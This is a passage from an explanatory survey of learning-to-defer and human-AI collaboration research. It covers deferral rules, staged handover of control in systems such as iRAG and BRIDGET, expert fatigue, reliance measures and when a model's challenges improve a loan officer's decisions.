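This is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. It hurt more than it helped because the same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the model. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could add only 5.1 percentage points to their accuracy. Fewer people agreed at first when it was wrong, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People also followed the prediction more when they were less sure of their own answer.

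The size of the loss depends on how often the model is wrong. In use, it labeled 57.7% of referred photographs correctly rather than 50%, and at that rate the same figures imply a net loss of less than one point. It is also unclear why announcing the deferral helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but they didn't measure response times. They doubt that the results will carry over to other data or to experts. Still, a loan program could easily follow the advice by telling the officer that the model is unsure and hiding its label until she has entered hers.

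Hiding the label leaves the expert without help on the hardest cases. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example of how strictly dividing cases between a model and an expert can waste information. The model knows one fact about a case and the expert knows another, and each alone is right half the time. Accuracy stays at 50% no matter how the program divides the cases, but a predictor that combined the two facts would do better.

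*Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model give guidance instead of an answer. For the beekeeper, it might point out that his income arrives in four months of the year and that few past applicants had a similar pattern. The user makes every decision, so this approach loses the savings that deferral offers.

Their method, SLOG, starts with a model that writes descriptions of images. The researchers collect ratings of the decisions people make after reading such descriptions, and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its text earns higher predicted ratings while staying close to the reference descriptions. In a test with pictures of colored blocks, a simple program made decisions from the text. The program's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false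 alarms, rose from 94.8 to 97.1. On chest X-rays, the predicted ratings rose for all three models tested, but this is weak evidence because SLOG trains the models to raise those predictions.

*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfGuide, a later system that makes the guidance shorter. It first flags possible findings on a chest X-ray, then gives arguments for and against each one. When two language models each played the doctor, the arguments raised F1 from 47.1 to 50.8 for one and from 42.3 to 48.9 for the other. But the doctor could review only the flagged findings, and the first step missed 43% of the real ones. A stricter setting would have missed far fewer, but it would have flagged more than 11 of the 14 possible findings on a typical image. The arguments could also mislead. The first step flagged eight of the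 nine collapsed lungs in the test set, and both simulated doctors rejected all eight after reading the arguments. The only human test so far involved two clinicians making 15 decisions each.

### When the call-backs are all alike

Even if each call-back is justified, a series of them can cause trouble. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues found in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) that deferral rules send people disproportionately many cases from classes that were rare in training. A model is usually less sure about a class when it has seen few examples of it.

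One study compared three rules for deciding when a model should defer to a person. One used only the model's confidence, one subtracted an estimate of the person's confidence from it, and one learned classification and deferral together. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. At 90% coverage, the rules should defer about a tenth of all images, but they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class.

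The researchers then made one class scarce in the training data for three other tasks. That class's share of deferred galaxy images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules and from 46% to 67% under the rule that estimated the person's confidence. Its share of deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90% under all three rules. In a task with ten classes, its share of deferred examples rose from about 6% to about 30%.

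To test how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to sort 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth, and one saw 90% non-smooth. Participants were not told during the task whether their answers were right. The table shows how often each group was right. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the group's overall accuracy.

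| Group | On smooth images | On non-smooth images | On all images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Both unbalanced groups did worst on the class they saw most. The researchers' statistical test found no significant difference between the groups overall, but a very clear interaction between group and class. If the two classes count equally, the groups' averages are close, at about 75%, 74% and 72%. But in an unbalanced stream, the person makes most decisions on the class where accuracy has dropped, which is why the last column shows a gap of about ten points.

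The result is the opposite of what one would expect from studies of airport screening, in which people who rarely see a weapon tend to miss it when one appears. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved like students who have answered "B" five times in a row on a multiple-choice exam and start to doubt themselves. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since the group that saw 90% smooth galaxies called only about 57% of them smooth.

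Their more direct evidence is weaker. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed from one answer to the other were more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. But this would happen even if nobody paid attention to runs. Long runs are mostly of the common class, so the change that ends them is usually to the rare class, and usually wrong. Someone as accurate as the 90% smooth group who judged every image independently would be right about 64% of the time when changing after a single answer, and 43% after a run of five. The researchers adjusted for differences between images, which may remove only part of this effect. They call these analyses exploratory.

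This is a practical problem whatever its cause. If a bank refuses few applicants, the officer could be called back mostly for people she should refuse, and she might start approving some of them because she doubts that so many should be refused. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, or designing deferral rules that account for the effect. BRIDGET's random checks might also help by adding ordinary cases to those she sees, though nobody has tested this.

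### When the expert gets tired

The deferral rule also assumes that the officer is equally good all day. Suppose her accuracy on cases like the beekeeper's falls from 85% in the morning to 70% by late afternoon. Then the expected loss from asking her rises from €200 to €350, which is more than the model's €300, so the program should keep the case. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

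Their method also uses the time and the expert's most recent known results to decide when to defer. They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It improved joint accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a rule that ignored time. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the changes in the expert's accuracy.

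Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual daily pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

This method assumes that the expert tires over time, whatever the program does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead treats her fatigue as a result of the call-backs themselves. In its system, FALCON, each question adds to her workload, and her accuracy first improves as she warms up and then declines. Asking about an easy case therefore costs €50 and may also worsen her answer to a hard one later. FALCON learns by trial and error when to ask, while keeping the total number of questions within set limits. It was more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage on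 four sets of images.

All the experts in those tests were simulated, and some tired very quickly. In one task, they were halfway through their decline after 50 to 100 images, and their accuracy eventually fell to between 40% and 50%, below the model's 65%. People don't always tire like this, and in the galaxy study their accuracy showed no decline over 150 images.

A program that stops calling a tired expert gets no new evidence of her performance, so it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest asking her occasionally to find out. BRIDGET's random checks couldn't serve this purpose as designed, because BRIDGET counts the officer's answer as correct. If she is tired and disagrees with the model, the model's track record falls.

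## When should control pass between the user and the model?

The belief score determines who handles each individual application. The loan officer also needs to know when to put the model in charge and when to take the work back.

### BRIDGET's two switches

BRIDGET starts with the officer in command. Mazzoni and colleagues let the model take over only when it has seen more than a set number of cases, its average track record exceeds a threshold, and the officer agrees. The track record threshold is there to check that the model matches the officer's current decisions.

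Once the model is in command, BRIDGET alerts the officer if it has called her back for low belief more than a set number of times, or if the average track record falls below a threshold. She can then choose whether to take command again. Either sign may indicate concept drift, which is a change over time in the data or in what counts as the right answer. If the bank opens a branch in a farming district, the model may be less confident about the new applicants and call the officer back more often. If the bank instead relaxes its policy on self-employment, the applicants look the same and the model stays just as confident, so only a comparison with the officer's own decisions will reveal the problem.

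Both alerts have weaknesses. The first counts call-backs since the handover, so it eventually goes off even if nothing is wrong. With a limit of 50, and low belief in 5% of cases, this happens after about 1,000 applications. A limit on call-backs per hundred applications would avoid this. The second uses an average, which can hide a weak record on one label. For example, 0.98 on "grant" and 0.62 on "refuse" average 0.80. The printed formula for the track record causes a worse problem. It divides by all past cases, so the average over two labels can't exceed 0.5, and a threshold above 0.5 would keep the model from ever taking command.

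BRIDGET's designers reported no experiments, so they gave no evidence that these conditions transfer control at the right time. They also left the limits for others to choose.

### iRAG's three states

Mazzoni and Failla first tested the idea with iRAG, the system that answers customer-support tickets by looking up earlier human decisions. For each new ticket, iRAG finds up to five similar past tickets and gives them to a language model along with their final answers. The language model never changes, so iRAG adapts only because its store of past tickets grows. It moves between three states according to the model's track record.

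| State | Who decides | What iRAG does | When it leaves this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent observer | User | Compares the model's answer with the user's, but doesn't show it | Record above 0.70 after about 30 comparisons: starts to challenge |
| Skeptical contestator | User | Shows the model's answer and the past tickets behind it when the two answers disagree | Record above 0.80: takes command. Below 0.55: goes silent |
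| Deferring surrogate | Model | Calls the user back when the model finds too little evidence to answer | User takes control, or a reported mistake leaves the record below 0.55: goes silent |

The gap between 0.70 and 0.55 stops iRAG from switching back and forth between challenging the user and staying silent. Suppose the model has matched the user in 22 of 31 comparisons, a plain record of 0.71. One more mismatch lowers it to 0.69. If 0.70 were the limit in both directions, iRAG would go silent then and could start challenging again after two more matches. With the lower limit at 0.55, iRAG goes silent only after ten mismatches in a row. The threshold for taking command is higher still, because a model should need at least as good a record to decide alone as to object.

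iRAG is less cautious than BRIDGET in two ways. It takes command automatically when the record passes 0.80, at which point about one in five of the model's answers still fails to match the final human one. The user can also put it in command earlier, whatever its record. And iRAG stores every final answer, including the model's own unreviewed ones, so an undetected mistake becomes a precedent for later tickets. BRIDGET learns only from cases that the user has decided.

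### A simulated year of support tickets

Mazzoni and Failla generated 2,000 tickets for an imaginary software product, 500 for each quarter of a year. The product changed with each quarterly release. From the second quarter on, either 10% or 40% of each quarter's tickets closely resembled earlier ones but had a new correct answer.

Three simulated people answered the tickets. The chief executive, the faultless expert described earlier, answered every ticket in the first quarter and the first 100 in each later quarter. She also took the hard tickets and some of the others. The domain expert was reliable only on billing tickets, and the intern only on easy ones. When an answer had changed since the previous quarter, the intern gave the old one.

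The researchers compared iRAG with a system with the same language model and the same periods of executive review, but no stages. Outside those periods, the model's answer was final unless it abstained. They ran four versions of iRAG ten times each at both levels of drift. The versions differed in whether the track record gave less weight to older comparisons and whether the search gave less weight to older tickets.

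| Wrong final answers | 10% drift | 40% drift |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| Model without stages | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| iRAG, range of the four versions | 5.5–7.6% | 9.5–10.5% |

Under light drift, the stages did not help. The two iRAG versions that searched old and new tickets equally did about as well as the simpler system, and the other two did worse. Under heavy drift, all four versions beat the simpler system by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

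The share of tickets the model decided alone helps explain the difference. Under heavy drift, the model disagreed with people more often, so its record took longer to reach 0.80 and iRAG spent more time challenging than deciding. The model decided 26–36% of all tickets alone, compared with 36–56% under light drift. Without stages, it decided 60% under heavy drift, which was nearly the maximum because the executive's review periods covered the other 40%.

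The system without stages could return difficult tickets to people, but it did so less than once per run on average, even though about 20% of the model's answers across all the experiments were wrong. The language model almost never flagged its answers as uncertain, so iRAG had to rely on its track record when it should have been able to rely on call-backs. A better call-back rule might therefore have closed much of the gap, but the researchers didn't compare iRAG with a trained deferral rule.

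The system without stages also did worse than iRAG on tickets whose answers hadn't changed. It got 3.4% wrong under light drift and 7.8% under heavy drift, compared with 2.7–5.0% for iRAG. Wrong answers in its store had probably begun to cause errors on other tickets.

### How quickly to forget

A system that faces drift has to discard outdated knowledge without losing what still holds, which is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off. In two versions of iRAG, a past ticket lost half its weight in the search after 500 newer ones. Under light drift, this prevented about 12 or 13 mistakes per run on tickets whose answers had changed, but caused 43 to 49 on the others. Under heavy drift, it prevented 16 to 23 and caused 18 to 26. Giving older tickets less weight therefore didn't reduce the total number of mistakes at either level, though it could still be worthwhile where acting on an outdated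 rule does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

In the simulation, fading the track record instead raised the share of tickets that the model decided alone by 5 to 8 percentage points. This had no clear effect on accuracy under light drift, but it raised the error rate by about 0.9 points under heavy drift. Only one of the two heavy-drift comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A faded record may describe the current model better, but here it mainly gave a mediocre model more control.

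The exact threshold also mattered a great deal. Under heavy drift, the model ended up in control in every run with a fading search, but in only 1 of the 20 runs without it. Yet the average final records were all between 0.78 and 0.80, so a slightly different threshold could have reversed many of these outcomes. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that such thresholds may be arbitrary and suggest learning them from data.

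### Perfect users and a perfect executive

The simulated users accepted a suggestion only when it was right. While iRAG was challenging them, a final answer could therefore be wrong only if both the user and the model were wrong, and a challenge could never do harm. Real users would reject some good suggestions and accept some bad ones. An average run contained about 200 challenges, and about half offered a right answer. Under heavy drift, iRAG's lead over the simpler system was 70 to 90 tickets per run, so users who handled those challenges badly could erase much of it.

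The executive also made the test easier. Because she was always right, agreeing with her in the first quarter was the same as being accurate. If she had shared the intern's outdated beliefs, a model that repeated them would have scored well and taken control sooner. Her role also required a lot of work, since she had to answer at least two of every five tickets. People working alone made all their mistakes on the other 1,200 tickets. On those tickets, the error rates under heavy drift were about 29% for people alone, 23% for the model without stages and 16–18% for iRAG.

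Another weakness was that the same language model wrote the answers and judged them, in separate calls. It recognised every exact copy of a correct answer, but also accepted 23% of the exact copies of human answers that the dataset marked as wrong. Some reported error rates may therefore be too low. The simulation shows that staged control can help when the model is overconfident and its users judge its suggestions well. Mazzoni and Failla plan a workshop to find out how real users respond.

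### When the track record goes stale

Once iRAG is in command, the model's answers become final without a human answer to compare them with, so its track record stops changing. Even if a new release makes half its answers wrong, the record stays at 0.80. In all 20 of the simulation's heavy-drift runs with a fading search, the final record was 0.80 with almost no variation, as one would expect if the record crossed the threshold and then froze.

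Users can still report mistakes, and each report lowers the record. But an answer that a user checks and finds correct adds nothing to it, so the record no longer measures how often the model is right. It also falls so slowly that, at iRAG's fading rate, a long record of 0.80 drops below 0.55 only after about 270 reported mistakes. A user would presumably have taken control before finding that many.

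*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much missing feedback can harm decisions about when to consult an expert. The paper's program receives a language model's confidence in each answer and either accepts the answer or sends the question to an expert. It can check the model's answer only by consulting the expert. A simple version estimates the model's accuracy at each level of confidence from the answers checked so far. If the first few answers checked at one level happen to be right, the program stops consulting the expert at that level and never corrects an estimate that was too high.

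The researchers ran this version 100 times on 100,000 mathematics questions. Its extra cost, compared with a program given the model's accuracy from the start, ranged from 11 to 10,658 and tended to be highest in the runs with the fewest requests to the expert.

The remedy is to assume that the model is as bad as the evidence reasonably allows. If the model has answered 90% of the checked questions correctly, the formula puts its accuracy at 15% after 10 checks, 68% after 100 and 84% after 1,000. The program therefore keeps asking until it has enough evidence to stop. In tests with three language models and three sets of questions, this version's extra cost was 2.5 to 25 times lower than the simple version's. However, the method assumes that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence stays fixed. If accuracy falls after the program has stopped asking, the program won't detect the drop.

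*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between mistakes and unnecessary abstentions for learners that get feedback only when they abstain. Over T cases, its method can limit mistakes to about T^μ with about T^(1−μ) unnecessary abstentions, where the designer chooses μ between 0 and 1. For 10,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means roughly 100 mistakes and 100 unnecessary abstentions, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 unnecessary abstentions. The paper proves that no method can improve on this trade-off in general as T grows.

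Periodic review supplies the missing comparisons. At the start of each quarter, iRAG gives up command if it has it, and the executive answers 100 tickets before iRAG can change state again. Giving up command first is essential, because 100 comparisons barely change a long record. If the model's agreement with her dropped from 80% to 60%, the record would fall only to about 0.77. That is too low for iRAG to retake command, but far above the 0.55 at which it would have lost it. The review also comes just after a release, when answers are most likely to have changed. Drift that began later in the quarter could go unnoticed for up to 400 tickets. Every run included these reviews, so the simulation can't show how much they contributed.

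*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a company's proposal for AI agents that earn independence, distinguishes three possible causes of a decline in an agent's record: the person's methods may have changed, the agent may have got worse, or the standard for judging it may have shifted. It recommends more observation in the first case, more review in the second and a new standard in the third. BRIDGET and iRAG always respond to a decline by offering or returning control to the person, which is a mistake if the person has got worse. The method that Mou and colleagues developed for tired experts instead gives the model more cases when the expert's accuracy drops. They warn that this reduces oversight if the model is also wrong, and say that experts should remain able to override the model.

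### Earning control in practice

Utah has approved a staged handover for an AI system that renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the company, Legion, must show more than 98% agreement between the system and the physicians. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, physicians check a random sample every month. At every stage, the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects danger signs such as suicidality, or if the patient asks.

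These figures allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first stage about 13% of the time, but would almost certainly fail the second. The monthly samples, if they are large enough, keep the record current without relying on the system's own uncertainty estimates. If agreement fell to 90%, a sample of ten would still show no disagreement 35% of the time.

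Other Utah pilots also relax review in stages. Doctronic will check 10% of its system's renewals in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review for a system that prescribes acne treatments. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks companies to publish the results that triggered each change of phase. Companies should also compare how often their systems disagree with physicians to how often physicians disagree with each other, because 98% agreement is hard to interpret without that comparison.

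*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) criticises a proposal to give a coding agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, because no measurement supports that figure. It recommends first deciding what difference in performance would justify more authority, then collecting enough cases to detect it. Each type of action needs its own record, since restarting a service is easier to undo than deleting a branch of code. The agent shouldn't get more authority if approvals rise but people also have to undo more of its actions.

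That last pattern may mean that reviewers have stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recognise the same danger in their own rule, which extends an agent's authority when people correct it less often. They recommend periodically planting test cases to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Like BRIDGET, their system requires a person's consent before the agent gains authority, but it withdraws authority automatically when corrections become too frequent. This is sensible where returning control too late leads to mistakes and returning it unnecessarily only takes extra time. One flaw in their rule is that the correction rate must be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that has never needed correction can't advance. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's output but didn't test these changes in authority.

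Returning control helps only if the person can still do the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls an observation from the 1980s that more reliable automation gives people less practice at taking over, and that the occasions when they must do so tend to be the hardest. If a model has rarely handed decisions back to a loan officer over the past year, she would have to judge unfamiliar applicants with little recent experience of ordinary ones. Regular review periods in which she decides every case would give her some of that practice and update the model's track record.

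## When does a challenge make the joint decision better?

While the loan officer is in command, a challenge affects the outcome only if she changes her decision. With two labels, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one. Over many decisions,

net gain = wrong decisions challenged and corrected − right decisions challenged and spoiled − cost of the interruptions

### One model, two officers

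Suppose the officer makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. The model challenges 60% of her wrong decisions and 5% of her right ones. She corrects 70% of the wrong decisions it challenges, but reverses 20% of the right ones it challenges. A colleague who uses the same model and responds to it in the same way gets only 1% of her own decisions wrong.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Officer (10% wrong) | Colleague (1% wrong) |
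|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions challenged | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 |
| Right decisions challenged | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
| Mistakes corrected | 42 | about 4 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 9 | about 10 |
| Accuracy before and after | 90% → 93.3% | 99% → 98.4% |

The model detects mistakes equally well in both cases. The results differ because the colleague makes so few mistakes that most challenges to her are false. The model is right in 57% of its challenges to the officer but only 11% of its challenges to the colleague. With these rates, challenges lower accuracy for anyone who makes mistakes in less than about 2.3% of cases. They can only lower the accuracy of someone who never makes mistakes, as happened with the simulated expert who was always right but accepted every challenge from a skeptical learner.

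Experiments usually involve tasks that people often get wrong. In two of the datasets that *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed, people working alone misjudged 12% of book reviews and 49% of hotel reviews. A model that helps them could still worsen the decisions of a professional who makes one mistake in a hundred.

### Where to set the threshold

Given the officer's response rates, challenging a single decision helps on average if the chance that she is wrong is above 22%, because 0.7 times that chance then exceeds 0.2 times the chance that she is right.

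That chance differs from the model's confidence because the user's answer is also evidence. Suppose the model gives "grant" a probability of 0.8 and the officer enters "refuse". If the model is well calibrated, and if the officer is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then by Bayes' rule the chance that she is wrong is 31%. For the colleague, it is 4%. The program should therefore challenge the officer but not the colleague. Challenging the officer requires model confidence of about 72%, and challenging the colleague requires about 97%.

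FRANK would challenge both, because the user's track record has so little effect on its skepticality score.

A stricter threshold could protect the colleague. Suppose the model challenged only 30% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of right ones. The colleague would correct about two mistakes and turn one right decision into a wrong one, for a small net gain. But the officer's net gain would fall from 33 decisions to 20, so the threshold should depend on how often the user errs.

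At the earlier costs of €1,000 per mistake and €50 of the officer's time per challenge, the 105 challenges she receives save €33,000 in mistakes and cost €5,250 in time. Counting that time further raises the chance of her being wrong above which a challenge is worthwhile, from 22% to 28%.

Challenges that lower accuracy can still save money when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose a bad loan costs €5,000 and turning away a good customer costs €1,000. If the colleague's 1,000 decisions are all approvals, these challenges save the bank about €8,300 after paying for her time. If the decisions are all refusals, the same challenges lose the bank about €48,000, because each challenge she wrongly accepts creates a bad loan. A bank with these costs should have its model challenge approvals more readily than refusals, which it would not learn from joint accuracy alone.

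### Measuring good and bad changes of mind

The 70% and 20% in the example correspond to two standard measures. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced both. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, among those where she was right at first and the model was wrong. Among the challenged decisions, the officer scores 70% on the first measure and 80% on the second. Both are necessary because someone who accepts every challenge scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

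Many studies instead report how often people agree with the model. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the model's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer.

Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction would distinguish the officer from someone who accepts challenges at random. If the program challenges every disagreement, the officer accepts 51 of 105 challenges and ends up agreeing with the model in 94.6% of cases. Suppose another officer makes the same initial decisions but accepts 51 challenges at random. Her agreement and switch fractions are identical, but she corrects only about 29 mistakes and reverses about 22 right decisions, so her accuracy rises to 90.7% instead of 93.3%. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do distinguish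 the two officers, and are 49% and 51% for her.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss. One comes from following advice too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. A perfect judge would accept all 60 true challenges and gain 60 correct decisions. A judge who accepted 51, all of them true, would gain 51, so both officers lose 9 by accepting too few challenges. The first loses another 18 by accepting some of the wrong ones, and the second loses about 44 more in the same way.

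A single score for appropriate reliance can improve simply because people follow a mostly accurate model more often, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to a model's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but didn't measurably help people distinguish right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

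*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Both measures require the user's first answer and the right answer. A skeptical learner always has the user's first answer when it challenges her, but it usually lacks the right answer. If FRANK treated the officer's final decision as the truth, every challenge she accepted would count as correct and every challenge she rejected would count as wrong, so she would score 100% on both measures whatever she did.

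### Learning when to speak

A program with enough data on past decisions can learn when advice is worth giving. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) take into account the time an expert spends on contradictory advice, and their program withholds advice when the expected improvement is too small to justify that time. In the simulations in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), advising on every case was best for people who always judged the advice correctly and lost no time over it. Other simulated people accepted advice only on cases they already got right, so the best policy was to give them no advice, and the program learned to do this.

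In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each would commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. An algorithm estimated the same risk. A second model, the advising policy, then used the case and both estimates to decide whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen trained this policy on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, labeling each by whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person.

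In the experiment, 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants. One group received no advice and another always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own. The other three groups saw it only on some cases, chosen at random, by the learned policy, or by a perfect policy based on whether the algorithm's estimate was closer. The linear score in the table is 1 minus the average error. The quadratic score squares the errors first, so it penalizes large ones more.

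| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| On random cases | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| When it was closer to the truth | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The learned policy showed the estimate in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. People using this policy did better than those who always saw the estimate, and about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.60 and 0.80. The gap between the learned policy and the perfect one is how much results could still improve by choosing better when to show the estimate.

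Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk". Compared with constant advice, the learned policy cut the share of harmless defendants rated high risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of risky defendants rated low risk from 42% to 51%. About a third of the defendants were risky, so for every 100 defendants, roughly ten fewer harmless ones were rated high risk and three more risky ones were rated low risk. Constant advice would have been better for a court that considered rating a risky defendant low risk more than about 3.3 times as harmful as rating a harmless one high risk.

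People also adopted the algorithm's estimate more often when they saw it less often. They copied it exactly in 73.5% of cases under the learned policy, 68.3% when the timing was random and 30.5% when they always saw it. Within the random group, those who happened to get less advice followed it more. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to discount it.

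Withholding advice affects people differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal finance questions. For about half of the participants, the adviser withheld its advice on two randomly chosen questions. This raised acceptance of its advice on later questions from 38.2% to 53.3% among people who considered themselves financial experts. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether the self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice. In the loan example, raising both acceptance rates by the same proportion would increase the officer's gain and the colleague's loss.

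Noti and Chen trained their policy to predict whether the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. Even when it is, advice might not improve her final answer, since she might ignore it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, directly address whether information improves her answer. They define the value of information as her chance of error without it minus her chance of error with it. The best policy is to show the information only where this value is positive. If the program may show it in only a limited number of cases, it should choose those with the highest values.

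Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore used data in which some people had judged each case with the information and others had judged it without, and trained models to predict how often people would be wrong in each condition.

In one dataset, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. They were right about 79% of the time on their own and 76% when they always saw a model's label. When the learned policy could show the label for up to 30% of emails, estimated accuracy rose to 81%. A simpler policy that showed the label whenever a classifier's prediction was uncertain never did better than showing nothing. An uncertain prediction indicates that a case is hard, but not that the label will help. In a second dataset, where people sorted noisy images into 16 categories, support raised accuracy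 from 77% to 85%. The learned policy reached 86%, but only when it could give support for up to 90% of images, so there was little to gain from selecting cases.

The researchers then tested the policy on 545 new participants, comparing it with letting people decide when to see the information. On images, people were right 80% of the time with the policy and 77% when they chose. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a clear difference. One possible reason is that people followed the email labels less often when they hadn't asked for them, 85% of the time compared with 96%. People don't ask for a challenge either, so they may also be less inclined to follow it. These tests had no groups that always or never saw the information, so they don't show whether the policy beat either of those simpler options with new users.

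How much an interruption burdens someone can also change from hour to hour. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, train a model to predict the results of each way of involving a person, including each choice of what to show her. When this burden changes, the program can recalculate the best choice without retraining the model.

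All these methods need cases with known answers. Noti and Chen had such cases because every defendant in their data had been released. A bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it could learn when to challenge approvals much more easily than when to challenge refusals.

### Asking a second person

A challenge requires the officer to judge her own work. The program could instead send the disputed application to another officer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement. A person and a model decide independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides.

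Let p be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the model. If all their mistakes are independent, the chance that a person and the model disagree is

d = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m

The accuracy of the final decision is then pm + pd, and each case needs 1 + d people on average. If p and m are both 0.9, accuracy is 97.2% and each case needs an average of 1.18 people. A majority vote in which a third person decides when the first two disagree is equally accurate but needs an average of 2.18 people.

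Real mistakes aren't independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. The researchers therefore recombined existing human and machine decisions from six datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, geopolitical forecasts and reoffending. The hybrid confirmation tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the model alone on all six datasets, so using it makes sense only if there is a reason to require a person's approval for every decision, such as legal accountability.

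*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with showing the first person the model's answer, which is closer to a challenge. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was more accurate on every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. When the model also explained its answer, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than chance.

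The tree performed better because people rarely changed their minds. When the model correctly disagreed with the first person, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose it 71% of the time. But when the model disagreed and was wrong, the first person kept the right answer 80% of the time, while the second person chose it only 47% of the time. Cases that misled the model often misled the second person too.

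At these rates, a second person is the better choice only if the model is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets, it was right in about 62%. The table applies the same rates to the two loan officers.

| Net change per 1,000 decisions | Officer (57% of challenges right) | Colleague (11% of challenges right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | +11 | −8 |
| Ask a second person | +19 | −22 |

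The colleague's figures are probably too pessimistic, because the rates come from tasks that people often got wrong. A second officer as careful as she is should reject many more false challenges. If that officer were right about 99% of the disputed cases as well, asking her would gain about five correct decisions per 1,000.

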